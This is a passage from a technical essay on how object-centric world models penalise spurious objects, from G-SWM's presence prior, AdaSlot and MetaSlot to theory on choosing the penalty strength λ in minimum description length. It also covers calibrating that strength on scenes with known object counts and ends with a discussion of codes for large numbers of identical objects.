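where H(q) is the entropy of an on–off variable, at most 1 bit. A candidate with q = 0.5 therefore costs about 15.6 bits. Summed over the candidates, the penalty is nearly proportional to the expected number of objects. If the prior were 0.5, the penalty would be 1 − H(q), which treats present and absent alike.

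In video, a model can also create duplicates by rediscovering objects it already tracks. This can happen in G-SWM because it carries known objects forward from frame to frame and also searches every frame for new ones. To limit this, the search takes the positions of known objects into account, and a rejection rule with an overlap threshold of 0.8 guards against proposals that repeat a known object. An extra loss applies the same 10^−10 prior to objects carried forward, which Lin and colleagues found helps the model drop duplicates. While this loss is on, it adds roughly 33 bits in almost every frame for an object that lasts through a 20-frame training clip, or more than 600 bits in all. An exact duplicate does nothing to offset those bits, whereas a real ball easily saves that many by making the video shorter to describe.

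In the main test, the model was given ten frames of bouncing balls and predicted the next ninety. When three balls collided with one another, the summed error in their positions over the first ten predicted frames was 0.24, compared with 0.41 and 1.00 for two earlier models. This test can't reveal objects that appear from nowhere, because Lin and colleagues switched off discovery after the first frame and fixed every existing object as present.

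They also reported tracking accuracy, which is more informative about surplus objects. It is 1 minus the ratio of errors to true objects, counting missed objects, false objects and swapped identities as errors. G-SWM scored between 0.976 and 0.997 on the four ball data sets, so it posited at most 2.4 false objects per 100 real ones, even on videos with sixteen balls. That is a good result, but the balls were plain discs of known colours, and the score doesn't separate the effect of the prior from that of the other safeguards.

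Slot attention replaced presence variables and by 2025 was the most widely used method in the field. Models like G-SWM place each object in a box, but boxes fit poorly when objects vary widely in scale and shape. Slot attention can give an object a region of any shape, but its basic form does not penalize the number of objects.

### Dropping slots

Slot attention starts with a fixed number K of slots, set to random values. An encoder turns the image into a feature vector for each location. Each location's attention weights add up to 1 across the slots, so the slots compete for it. Each slot then moves towards the average of the features, weighted by its share of each location. The attention and update steps repeat a few times, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the slots.

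If the number of slots, K, is larger than the number of objects, the extra slots represent parts of objects or pieces of the background, which often improves the reconstruction. If K is too small, several objects share a slot. Using the same K for a whole data set therefore causes errors whenever the images contain different numbers of objects.

Fan, Bai and colleagues, in *Adaptive Slot Attention*, a 2024 paper, let the number vary by image. Their method, AdaSlot, begins with a generous number of slots, and a small network computes a probability of keeping each one. The method then samples a keep-or-drop decision for every slot and reconstructs the image from the slots it keeps. Training minimises

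reconstruction error + λ × expected number of slots kept.

Without the second term, the model tends to keep every slot. The term makes a slot worth keeping only if dropping it would raise the reconstruction error by more than λ. Like G-SWM's penalty, this one is proportional to the expected number of objects. But λ is in units of reconstruction error rather than bits, so the penalty's strength depends on how the model measures error. Fan and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for synthetic images and 0.5 for photographs.

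A dropped slot must stop contributing to the image. Fan and colleagues tried setting the slot's vector to zero and replacing it with a learned placeholder, but in both cases the decoder still assigned part of the image to the slot. Setting the slot's mask to zero worked better. The method decides whether to keep each slot independently, to avoid searching all 2^K subsets of K slots. As a result, if two slots represent the same cup and each has a 50% chance of being kept, the method keeps both a quarter of the time and drops both a quarter of the time. Fan and colleagues expect the earlier competition between slots to resolve most such cases.

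The table compares AdaSlot with DINOSAUR, a slot-attention model with a fixed number of slots, on three data sets. MOVi-C (up to 10 objects) and MOVi-E (up to 23) contain synthetic scenes, and COCO contains photographs. Each entry gives grouping score / recall, both in percent. The grouping score (the adjusted Rand index) is 0 for a chance grouping and 100 for a perfect division into objects. Recall is the share of pixel pairs from the same real object that the model also groups together, so it falls when the model splits objects.

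| Images | AdaSlot | All slots kept | Best fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOVi-C | 75.6 / 86.7 | 66.4 / 71.3 (11 slots) | 73.2 / 85.0 (6 slots) |
| MOVi-E | 76.7 / 80.3 | 62.0 / 57.8 (24 slots) | 76.0 / 87.8 (9 slots) |
| COCO | 39.0 / 66.4 | 20.8 / 26.6 (33 slots) | 41.9 / 70.1 (6 slots) |

On all three data sets, AdaSlot split objects much less often than a model that kept all its slots. It did only slightly better than the best fixed number of slots on synthetic scenes, and worse than a fixed six slots on photographs. However, finding the best fixed number requires labelled images or several rounds of training. AdaSlot also used more slots when synthetic scenes had more objects, though its count was less accurate for scenes with very few or very many.

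These scores cover only pixels that belong to real objects. A surplus slot that models a patch of empty floor doesn't affect them.

Another experiment by Fan and colleagues comes closer to counting spurious objects. They trained a small network to name the category of the object in each slot of a MOVi-C scene and matched its answers to the real objects. With all 11 slots, the network correctly named 77.9% of the real objects, but only 44.0% of its answers were correct. With AdaSlot, the figures were 59.3% and 63.1%.

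These percentages can be turned into counts. Eleven slots with 44.0% correct answers give 4.8 correct answers per scene. If those cover 77.9% of the objects, there are about 6.2 objects in a scene. (The models with three, six and nine slots give the same number.) By the same reasoning, AdaSlot kept about 5.8 slots per scene:

| Per scene | 11 fixed slots | AdaSlot |
|---|---|---|
| Slots | 11.0 | 5.8 |
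| Correct answers | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Wrong or surplus answers | 6.2 | 2.1 |

The penalty removed about four bad entries per scene, along with about one good one. It also brought the average number of slots close to the true number of objects, but more than a third of the remaining entries were wrong or surplus, so a system can get the average count nearly right and still list many objects incorrectly. Some of the wrong entries were real objects that the small network misnamed, so 2.1 is an upper limit on the number of spurious slots.

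AdaSlot adds the same penalty, λ, for every slot it keeps, whatever the slot contains. A small object affects few pixels, so dropping it raises the error only slightly. This may be one reason the method has trouble with small, crowded objects, a limitation that Fan and colleagues acknowledge. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether objects are of the same kind, so a tenth identical cup adds as much to it as the first.

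### Merging slots that match

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MetaSlot*, remove duplicates by comparing slots with a shared list of prototypes. The list has 512 entries, which the system learns from the whole data set. For each image, the method works in two rounds:

1. Ordinary slot attention produces a first set of slots.
2. The system finds the prototype nearest to each slot. If several slots match the same prototype, it keeps the first and masks the others.
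3. The matched prototypes become the starting values for a second round of slot attention, in which only the surviving slots take part.

A prototype is often a poor initial match for the object in the image, so the system adds noise to the image features in the second round and reduces it to zero by the last step. After each training step, every prototype moves slightly towards the average of the final slots that matched it. If no slot matches a prototype for a long time, the system replaces it with a slot from the current images that resembles no active prototype.

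This design allows only one slot per prototype, with no λ and no penalty in bits, so its effect depends on what a prototype represents. If a train occupies three slots and all three match the prototype for trains, the rule correctly merges them. But if two identical cups stand on a table and both match the prototype for cups, the same rule removes a real cup. Slots can encode position as well as appearance, so the two cups may match different prototypes, but the rule doesn't guarantee this. Under a description-length code, by contrast, the second cup takes fewer bits to describe than the first.

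Liu and colleagues report that MetaSlot significantly outperforms other forms of slot attention on synthetic and real images. They rebuilt the competing models so that all used the same image encoder and training settings. In one example, a model with a fixed number of slots splits a train into unrelated parts, while MetaSlot keeps it whole. They also criticise AdaSlot for not improving on standard slot attention with real-world images, which is consistent with AdaSlot's COCO score. A test for the problem of identical cups would need scenes with several copies of the same object and a separate score for copies that the system merged by mistake.

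Neither method ended the difficulty, since Chatzisavvas and colleagues and Moon and colleagues were still working on duplicated and split objects in 2026.

### Penalising the steps of a program

Some world models explain a change in the scene with a short program. In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a system called NEO on pairs of images x and y, where y is x after unknown operations, such as a rotation followed by a move to the left. Without descriptions or labels, NEO has to learn a set of basic operations and find a sequence of them that turns x into y.

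NEO first encodes x as a state. At each step, one network selects an operation from a learned list and another applies it to produce the next state. A decoder turns every state into an image ŷ_k, where k is its position in the sequence, so the system can check how close each stage comes to the target. It then chooses the k that minimises

λ^k ℓ(y, ŷ_k),

where ℓ is the reconstruction loss and λ is greater than 1. Training uses only the error at the chosen stage. Baek and colleagues introduced this rule because a fixed program length would force simple changes into needlessly many steps, and the resulting operations would be too specific to reuse.

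They present the rule as an application of minimum description length, but it differs from a two-part code. A code adds a fixed number of bits for each step, while this rule requires each step to divide the loss by more than λ. With λ = 1.1, a step must remove at least 9.1% of the remaining loss, however large or small that loss is. Compare this with a code that names one of 16 operations at each step, using 4 bits:

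| Loss before the step | Loss after the step | Two-part code (4 bits per step) | λ^k rule (λ = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 950 bits | accepts, since it saves 50 bits | rejects, since it saves only 5% |
| 100 bits | 80 bits | accepts, since it saves 20 bits | accepts, since it saves 20% |
| 10 bits | 9 bits | rejects, since it saves 1 bit | accepts, since it saves 10% |

The multiplicative rule is convenient because λ doesn't need adjusting when the units of the loss change. But it is strictest when the fit is poor and most lenient when the fit is nearly perfect, so it is least able to exclude spurious steps that correct tiny errors.

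The rule also doesn't penalise the operations themselves. Suppose the true operations are "left", "down", "rotate" and "paint". There are 4 programs with one step and 16 with two. If NEO's list has room for 20 operations, it could learn a separate one for each program, such as "left-and-down", and explain every training pair in a single step. The programs would be as short as possible, but this would defeat the purpose of learning reusable parts. The pattern-mining algorithm Krimp avoids the equivalent problem by adding a penalty for each entry in its code table. NEO's designer instead limits the list by fixing its size in advance, without knowing the true number of operations. Another loss requires each intermediate state to correspond to a valid image, which discourages some shortcuts but doesn't rule out combined operations.

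When NEO explains a new pair of images, it no longer uses λ. It adds steps until the error falls below a fixed threshold, so the threshold determines how many of the learned operations it uses. The length penalty still has an indirect effect because it influences which operations the system learns during training.

Baek and colleagues evaluate a program by inferring it from one pair of images and applying it to a second pair produced by the same true program. This is a good test for spurious steps, because a step that accounts for an accidental detail of the first pair will probably cause an error in the second. They report that NEO's programs transfer to new pairs, and that NEO can combine its operations into sequences longer than any in training.

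But the test measures predicted images, not objects. NEO's state is a set of numbers without a list of objects, and its penalty doesn't depend on what the state contains. A state that represented three cups where there are two would get no larger penalty, as long as it led to the right image.

The programs in Ferré's ARC system do refer to objects, and the system measures both objects and calculations in bits, so it can weigh an extra object against an extra rule. It also prunes its model at the end. The penalty for a given addition stays the same throughout the search instead of shrinking as the fit improves. But the designer has to write the language for describing objects by hand, whereas NEO learns its operations from images.

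### Objects that a system never proposes

Penalties apply only to candidate objects that a system proposes. The AXIOM agent adds a slot only when no existing slot explains a pixel. G-SWM, using its grid cells, and the slot-attention models likewise find objects in image features. Some of these systems can track an object after it goes behind another, but none would propose a cup inside a cupboard that has never been open.

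This restriction excludes many spurious objects, as a prior would. In the description-length code for the table, claiming that the closed cupboard holds a cup somewhere added only about 6 bits. The systems here avoid such cups without any penalty because their search never reaches them.

Proposing objects only from visible pixels also excludes real objects that are hidden. In Little and Gureckis's experiment, people inferred hidden pegs from the way a pendulum swung. A model with this restriction would have to explain the change in the swing another way, such as by adding a new pattern of motion for the pendulum. It would then have the right number of visible objects, but an extra rule in place of the peg.

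## How strong should the penalty be?

Designers of world models have set the penalty at very different strengths, but they use different codes and units, so their settings can't be compared directly. When both parts of a two-part code are measured in bits, though, the obvious default is λ = 1, which gives a bit of model the same weight as a bit of data.

### The case for λ = 1

If the code lengths are the designer's actual probabilities in another form, λ = 1 is simply Bayes's theorem. To see what other values do, divide the whole objective by λ. The same model still wins, and the objective becomes

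L(M) + L(D | M)/λ,

which amounts to raising the likelihood to the power 1/λ. With λ = 2, two observations count as one. With λ = 0.5, every observation counts twice.

In the earlier detector example, one report makes a cup 15% probable and a second raises that to 77%. A system with λ = 0.5 reaches 77% after one report, while a system with λ = 2 needs two reports to reach 15%. If the error rates are right and the reports are independent, both systems misjudge the strength of their evidence.

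Duersch and Catanach (2021), in *Parsimonious Inference*, defend the Bayesian weighting by arguing that no other way of revising degrees of belief is consistent with logic. Their objective is the information a model provides about the data, minus the information needed to describe the prior and the information gained about the parameters. All three terms are in the same unit, so there is no penalty strength to choose. They criticize ordinary penalties on a network's weights for lacking a principle that sets the strength, so that people have to tune it by cross-validation (repeated tests on data held back from training).

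Cross-validation does badly on small data sets. Duersch and Catanach fitted degree-20 polynomials to 12 points, holding out one point at a time to decide when to stop training. The resulting curves had artefacts that followed individual points, and using 1,000 extra points only to decide when to stop didn't remove them. Their own method found much simpler curves without holding out any data.

The case for λ = 1 assumes that the code matches the true probabilities. A code that treats fifty near-identical frames from a still camera as independent counts the same evidence up to fifty times, and a λ of up to 50 would undo that. Correcting the code would be better, but nobody can write down the true probability of every shadow and reflection on a table. In practice, we therefore need to know what λ = 1 does when the model is somewhat wrong.

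### Why λ = 1 can fail with unlimited data

Minimum description length (MDL) can select a poor predictor no matter how much data is available. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) studies predictors that assign one of two labels to each example, such as "cup" or "no cup" to an image patch. It constructs problems in which the best available predictor is wrong on 20% of new examples, but MDL continues to select one that is wrong on almost 36%.

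A simplified version of their construction shows how this happens. One good predictor errs on 10% of examples. There are also infinitely many bad predictors, each of which errs on 25% of examples, independently of the others once the label is given. With 1,000 training examples, the chance that a particular bad predictor gets them all right is 0.75^1,000, or about 2^−415, so one of the first 2^415 or so probably does. That predictor takes about 430 bits to name, including some overhead, and has no errors to list. The good predictor takes 3.3 bits to name and about 464 to say which 100 examples it got wrong. MDL therefore selects the bad predictor, which misclassifies a quarter of new examples.

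More data doesn't help. With 10,000 examples, the totals are about 4,170 bits for a lucky predictor and 4,690 bits for the good one, so the wrong predictor wins by a wider margin.

MDL at λ = 1 converges on the truth under very broad conditions when the model is correct, but the model here is wrong. It treats the good predictor's mistakes as pure noise, even though the bad predictors carry independent information about the label and a majority vote among many of them would almost always be right. The model can't represent this vote because it allows only one predictor at a time. The labels are therefore more compressible than the good predictor's code length suggests, and a lucky predictor gets some of that compression without getting better at predicting new labels.

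The proof also requires that the set of predictors be flexible without limit (infinite VC dimension) and that the prior fall slowly enough for the kth predictor to take only about log₂ k bits to name. If it takes d times as many bits, the provable gap shrinks. Giving the good predictor a large prior probability does not prevent the failure, since the result holds for any value below 1. Bayesian averaging over predictors can also fail, though Grünwald and Langford prove an upper bound on its long-run average error.

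They also describe a rule that does converge on the best predictor. It minimises the training error plus

√[(ln(1/P(c)) + ln m) / 2m],

where P(c) is the prior probability of predictor c and m is the number of examples. Relative to MDL, this rule penalises complexity more and more heavily as m grows.

### The worst case at every λ

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, worked out how bad the error can get for every strength of penalty. Let |h| be the description length of a predictor h, and L_S(h) the fraction of the m training examples that it gets wrong. Their rule selects the h that minimises

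λ|h| + log₂ C(m, m L_S(h)),

considering only predictors with a training error of at most 1/2. C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of m, so the second term is the number of bits needed to say which examples h gets wrong. It is close to m H(L_S(h)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p.

Let h* be a good predictor with a short description, and L* its error rate on new data. For λ up to 1, the worst error that the rule can approach as the data grow is

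1 − 2^(−H(L*)/λ).

A predictor with true error rate q has probability (1 − q)^m of making no errors on m training examples, so describing the lucky predictor takes about −m log₂(1 − q) bits. It beats h* when λ times that number is less than m H(L*). Solving for the largest such q gives the formula. Zhu and Srebro prove that the error can't be worse than this, and that some combination of prior and data comes arbitrarily close to it.

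For λ above 1, the greatest danger comes from predictors that are lucky on most examples but not all. The worst error is then the q that solves

min over p of [λ KL(p‖q) + H(p)] = H(L*).

KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits of luck per example that a predictor with true error q needs to reach training error p. For L* = 0.1, the two formulas give:

| λ | Worst limiting error |
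|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.11 |

No fixed λ brings the worst case down to L*. The relative damage is greatest when the good predictor is nearly perfect: with L* = 0.01 and λ = 1, the limit is about 0.054, more than five times as high. A λ that changes with the amount of data can do better or worse:

| How λ changes with m | Worst limiting error |
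|---|---|
| Tends to 0 | Up to 1, so the selected predictor may be wrong almost always |
| Stays fixed at 1 or more | Above L*, but below 1/2 |
| Stays fixed below 1 | Above L*, and below 1/2 only if H(L*) < λ |
| Grows without limit, but more slowly than m/log m | L* |
| Grows in proportion to m, above 10m | Up to 1/2, no better than guessing |

In the last case, the penalty is so strong that the rule picks whatever has the shortest description, regardless of the data. Zhu and Srebro leave open what happens between m/log m and 10m.

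They also bound the error at finite m. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on λ, the excess over L* is at most a constant times

1/λ + λ(|h*| + log₂ m)/m,

provided that L* isn't close to 1/2. A larger λ reduces the first term, which comes from overfitting, and increases the second, which comes from ignoring data. The two are equal at

λ = √(m / (|h*| + log₂ m)).

With 10,000 examples and |h*| = 100 bits, this gives λ ≈ 9.4. With a million examples it gives about 91. So λ should grow roughly as the square root of the amount of data, but these particular values aren't settings to copy, because the theorem's constant is unspecified and nobody knows |h*| before finding h*.

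Setting λ = 1 isn't entirely safe even when the model is correct. The learner eventually converges, but no single amount of data is enough for every prior and source. If one amount must be enough for all of them, the best bound Zhu and Srebro obtain is 2L*(1 − L*), or 18% when L* is 10%.

### What carries over to counting objects

These theorems concern binary classification in the worst case. They don't limit the number of spurious cups in a scene, and a λ of 9.4 for a classifier implies nothing about the right λ for a model of the objects on a table. The lower bounds also depend on an unlimited supply of predictors that fit the data by chance, independently of one another, whereas the extra objects that could explain one picture compete for the same pixels. Zhu and Srebro note that with many particular priors even λ = 0 does only limited harm.

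Some of the conditions hold for objects. If every object takes 24 bits, there are about 2^(24n) ways to fill a scene with n objects, and each takes about 24n bits. If scenes are listed from shortest description to longest, the kth therefore takes about log₂ k bits, which corresponds to the slowly falling prior that Grünwald and Langford assumed. Object models also treat whatever the objects leave unexplained as noise, although it contains shadows, textures and reflections.

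Direct evidence shows that small errors of this kind inflate counts. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* describes a simulation in which 99% of the data came from two Gaussians and 1% from a distribution of another shape. The inferred number of components still rose as the sample grew. On measurements of gene activity in mouse brain cells, the model found the right number of cell types from 100 cells, but found more and more as the sample grew towards 3,008.

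The remedy from classification is harder to apply here. Suppose an extra object takes 24 bits to describe and corrects a slight error in a real cup's shape, saving 0.01 bits per observation. With penalty weight λ, the object enters the model after m observations if 0.01m > 24λ. This takes 2,400 observations at λ = 1 and 5.76 million at λ = √m, so a penalty that grows as √m only delays the extra object. To keep it out permanently, λ has to grow in proportion to m, which is faster than the growth rates for which Zhu and Srebro prove convergence.

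The conflict arises because prediction and counting are different goals. The extra object improves prediction very slightly, so a rule for making the best predictions should eventually accept it, even though a rule for counting cups never should.

### Letting the data choose λ

A designer can try to learn λ instead of picking it by hand. Minimising L(D | M) + λL(M) over λ doesn't work, because λ = 0 always gives the smallest total. The prior has to remain a proper probability distribution as λ changes, so that weakening the penalty on large object counts takes probability away from small ones.

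Empirical Bayes sets the penalty from data by choosing the prior's parameters to maximise the model evidence across many scenes. For a geometric count prior, the best penalty per object depends only on the average count. If scenes contain two cups on average, the penalty is log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. But the system has to infer those counts, and if a poor model of shadows makes it find an average of three cups per scene instead of two, the penalty falls to log₂(4/3), or 0.42 bits, which makes the next spurious cup slightly easier to add. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* proves that setting priors from the data doesn't, in general, stop the number of components from growing.

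Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show the same weakness in regression in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They generated data in which 4 of 50 input variables affected the outcome. Half the observations were identical points at zero that fitted perfectly, and the others were noisier than average. The model's assumption of constant noise was therefore wrong. Standard Bayesian inference gave most of its weight to models with far too many variables and recovered only at very large sample sizes. It performed very well when the noise was constant. In a related experiment with a fixed set of variables, choosing λ by maximising the evidence made the penalty much too weak.

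A prior on λ doesn't solve this. Duersch and Catanach go further and put a prior on descriptions of priors, with shorter descriptions more probable. This is a sensible way to express uncertainty about λ, and it works well when the rest of the model is right. Otherwise, the likelihood that overstates the evidence for extra structure also distorts the posterior for λ.

Another approach is to choose the λ that best predicts new data, but its success depends on how the predictions are scored. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, cross-validation with the logarithmic score failed because a weighted average of many poor, overcomplicated models scored better than the best single model. Their method, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order for each candidate λ. Before each new observation, it forms a posterior with the likelihood raised to the power 1/λ. It then averages the losses of the individual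 models under that posterior instead of scoring their combined prediction, and selects the λ with the lowest total loss. The candidates ranged from 1 to 256, and in one example with 100 data points it chose about 2.5.

SafeBayes quickly found the right number of variables and did only slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct. Its scoring also suits a robot that plans from one list of objects, because the robot's plans depend on the quality of that list, not on an average over many lists.

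For many models, however, predictive accuracy gives almost no guidance for choosing λ. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues prove in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) that once the posterior has concentrated around one set of parameters, changing λ hardly affects the model's predictions. They simulated 1,000 data sets from a Gaussian and varied λ between 0.01 and 100. With moderate amounts of data, predictive accuracy barely changed over most of that range. In small samples λ did matter, but cross-validation often chose an extreme value that ignored either the data or the prior. These results are compatible with SafeBayes's success, because Grünwald and van Ommen's posteriors had not concentrated. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush still describe the choice of λ as an open question in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026).

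If a model places a duplicate cup in exactly the same place as a real one, its predictions of the next frame from the same camera don't change, so no score on such frames can detect the duplicate. The duplicate does cause an error if someone lifts the cup and the model predicts that another remains. Held-out data should therefore include new viewpoints and scenes in which something has moved.

### Allowing for an approximate model

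If the model is only approximately right, it makes little sense to demand that it match the data exactly. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, suppose that the observations are a slightly corrupted version of data that the model could have produced. They condition on the two being close instead of identical, with a parameter α that sets how close. In practice, this is nearly the same as standard inference in which n observations count as only

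1 / (1/n + 1/α)

observations. That corresponds to λ = 1 + n/α. With little data λ is close to 1, and with a lot of data it grows in proportion to n. However long the record, it never counts as more than α observations.

Their simplest example tests whether a coin is fair when recording errors might shift the observed frequency of heads by about 0.02. This tolerance gives α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. If the observed frequency is 0.51, standard inference rejects the fair coin once there is enough data, while the coarsened version keeps it. If the frequency is 0.56, well outside the tolerance, both reject it. Another example fitted symmetric Gaussians to data from two groups with lopsided distributions. The standard posterior favoured more and more groups as the data grew, while the coarsened one stayed at two.

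With α = 1,250, the extra object that saves 0.01 bits per observation can save at most 12.5 bits in total, so it never overcomes its 24-bit penalty. A faint but real object that saves 0.05 bits per observation enters the model after about 780 observations, compared with 480 at λ = 1. An object that saves less than 24/1,250, or about 0.019, bits per observation is never added, even if it is real. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that the method is too cautious when the model is better than expected.

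Another problem is that the penalty can become too strong as a world model accumulates observations. Suppose a cup is visible in 50 frames and saves 20 bits in each, or 1,000 bits in all. After 10,000 frames λ is 9, so the cup needs to save only 216 bits and the system keeps it. After a million frames λ is 801, and the system would drop the cup because it would need to save more than 19,000 bits. For each object, n should therefore be the number of observations that bear on that object, not the length of the whole record.

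Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, apply the tolerance to each component separately. They fit models with K = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and measure the discrepancy D_k between component k and the data assigned to it. They then select the smallest K that minimises

Σ_k max(0, D_k − ρ),

where ρ is the discrepancy they are willing to tolerate. Suppose a single blob describes a cup with a discrepancy of 0.3, two blobs describe it with 0.1 each, and ρ is 0.4. Both sums are zero, so the method selects one blob. If one blob covered two separate cups with a discrepancy of 1.5, the sum would be 1.1, and the method would prefer two.

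In simulations with two or three dimensions, this method gave the wrong number of clusters in 18% of data sets, compared with at least 40% for three common alternatives, none of which penalized description length.

### Calibrating on scenes with known counts

Each of these methods still needs a setting (λ, α or ρ). The most direct way to choose it is to test the system on scenes with known answers. Li and colleagues took this approach with measurements of blood cells that experts had sorted by hand. On six data sets, the same tolerance, ρ ≈ 1.16, gave the best agreement with the experts. It transferred well to six others, where agreement averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coarsening also averaged 0.91, but its best α differed greatly between data sets, and it took 30 hours instead of 2. An older, simpler rule, which stops adding clusters when the fit stops improving noticeably, averaged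 0.95, mostly because it did much better on one data set.

The same approach can be used for objects:

1. **Express every term in bits.** For squared error with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, divide the sum of squares by 2σ² ln 2. An error in σ acts as a hidden change in λ. If the true σ is 0.4 and the code uses 0.2, the fit counts four times too heavily, as if λ were 1/4. Estimate σ before adjusting λ, and keep any reward for finding objects out of the total.
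2. **Collect scenes with known counts.** Simulation supplies these cheaply, and a smaller set of labelled real scenes checks the simulator. Include empty tables, identical cups side by side, partly hidden cups, shadows and reflections. If the simulator draws cups with exactly the shapes that the model assumes, the test will make λ = 1 look better than it is.
3. **Sweep λ over a wide range,** for instance by doubling it from 1/8 to 64. At each value, match the model's objects to the real ones and count invented and missed objects separately. Duplicates and fragments count as invented. A comparison of totals isn't enough, because one invented cup and one missed cup cancel out.
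4. **Plot invented objects against missed ones** and look for a range of λ where neither changes much.
5. **Check stability.** Repeat the sweep with other random starting points, with half as many frames and with twice as many. If the count keeps rising with the number of frames, a fixed λ won't do, and a tolerance such as α or ρ is a better choice.
6. **Leave unequal costs to the decision rule.** If overlooking a cup is 20 times as costly as checking an empty spot, the robot should check wherever the probability of a cup exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Lowering λ instead would put the cost into the beliefs, where it would mislead every other task that uses them.

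Suppose a sweep gives these invented results for every 100 real objects:

| λ | Invented objects | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 2 |
| 1 | 18 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 16 | 3 | 14 |
| 32 | 2 | 35 |

Any value from 2 to 8 gives similar results, and 4 leaves room for error on both sides. When no labelled data exist, Li and colleagues recommend a similar check, looking for the first substantial range of ρ over which the same number of components remains best. They warn that stable ranges at higher tolerances may give too few components. In the cup example, a system that merged every pair of neighbouring cups would also give a very stable count.

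The decision rule in the last step requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the objects to which the system gives a probability of 80% should be real. If only 60% are, the system is overconfident, and a larger λ within the stable range may be better.

Even when the true number of objects is unknown, a designer can recognise a badly chosen penalty from its symptoms. When the penalty is too weak, the number of objects in the model rises as more frames of an unchanged scene arrive. Some of these objects explain only a few pixels, move in lockstep with a neighbour or vanish when the camera moves, and different random starts give different counts. When the penalty is too strong, the model merges neighbouring cups, omits small objects and adds real objects only after many frames. The part of the image it leaves unexplained then contains recognisable shapes, and the estimated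 noise is higher than the camera's own. Such shapes can also remain because the model has the wrong shape for a kind of object. Moving the objects helps to distinguish the two cases, because a missing cup can move independently, unlike a badly modelled handle.

### Does the form of the penalty matter?

A well-chosen strength can't make up for penalising the wrong thing. Abudy and colleagues compared MDL with two standard penalties on a network's weights, L1 (the sum of their absolute values) and L2 (the sum of their squares), on six formal languages. On one of these, matched parentheses, MDL came much closer to the optimum than either penalty. The genetic search they used could change both the structure and the weights of a network. The table shows how far the selected network's test loss was from the theoretical optimum, in percent.

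| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a and b | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal numbers of a, b and c | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Matched parentheses | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Matched parentheses and brackets | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

MDL came closest to the optimum on all six. On parentheses with brackets, both weight penalties did worse than no penalty, although the runs without a penalty still had a cap on the network's total description length. Abudy and colleagues point out that a single weight could in principle store an entire text corpus in its digits. A penalty on each slot but not on its contents has a similar weakness, because a system can reduce it by packing two cups into one slot.

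The advantage was much smaller when the search could change only the weights. Every method then stayed within 0.2% of the optimum on the first two languages, and L1 and L2 were off by 1.1% and 1.2% on matched parentheses. The form of the penalty therefore mattered most when the learner could add structure, as a world model does when it adds objects.

MDL at λ = 1 also erred in the opposite direction. For parentheses with brackets, it replaced a perfect 579-bit network with an imperfect 327-bit one. This shortened the model by 252 bits and lengthened the encoding of the training data by only about 9. Keeping the perfect network would have required a λ below about 0.035. A value far below 1 can be right when there is little data and the code uses many bits for structure. This may help explain why Ferré's settings, equivalent to λ = 0.1 and later 0.01, worked on puzzles with three examples.

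People don't seem to apply a single strength either. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, showed 202 participants sets of ten dots and asked which of two shapes had produced them. Bayesian model evidence penalises a flexible shape in several ways, and the experiment measured how much weight participants gave to each, with 1 being ideal. They gave a weight of 4.66 to the number of dimensions but only 0.23 to the range of distinguishable possibilities that a shape covers, so no single value of λ would reproduce both.

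Changing λ also cannot correct a code that ranks descriptions wrongly. Ferré's early system chose a full rectangle with two spurious points over the single irregular shape that was there. Both descriptions reproduce the cells exactly, and the same factor multiplies both lengths, so the description with the spurious points scores better at every positive λ.

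## Does a short description rule out a vast number of objects?

A two-part code protects against adding a spurious third cup to a table because it has to describe that cup separately. It gives much less protection against a hypothesis that adds an enormous number of identical objects at once, since one short description can cover them all.

### The price of another copy

In the grid code for the table, listing 25 cups in irregular positions takes 25 × 24 = 600 bits, or about 516 with a code for unordered sets. If the same cups stand in a regular five-by-five grid, describing them takes about 47 bits, which cover their kind, their attributes, one position, two spacings and the numbers of rows and columns. Extending the grid to a thousand rows and a thousand columns adds about 31 bits, plus a few for the larger table, and multiplies the number of cups by 40,000.

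So the description-length penalty grows in proportion to the number of objects only when the description has to locate each one to match the observations. A million extra cups on the table would contradict the picture, but a million on a planet nobody has seen would not, just as the cup in the unopened cupboard does not. The description can define the kind of object and state how many there are without placing each one.

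The length of that statement depends on the code for numbers. The table compares a separate 24-bit entry for each object with two ways of stating the number N once. The first encodes N with the integer code from earlier, which takes 2 log₂ N + 1 bits. The second works when N is a power of two and uses the same code for the exponent.

| Copies N | Separate entries | N in the integer code | Exponent in the integer code |
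|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | 24,576 bits | 21 bits | 7.6 bits |
| 2^100 | 3 × 10^31 bits | 201 bits | 14.3 bits |
| 2^(2^100) | 24 × 2^(2^100) bits | 2.5 × 10^30 bits | 201 bits |

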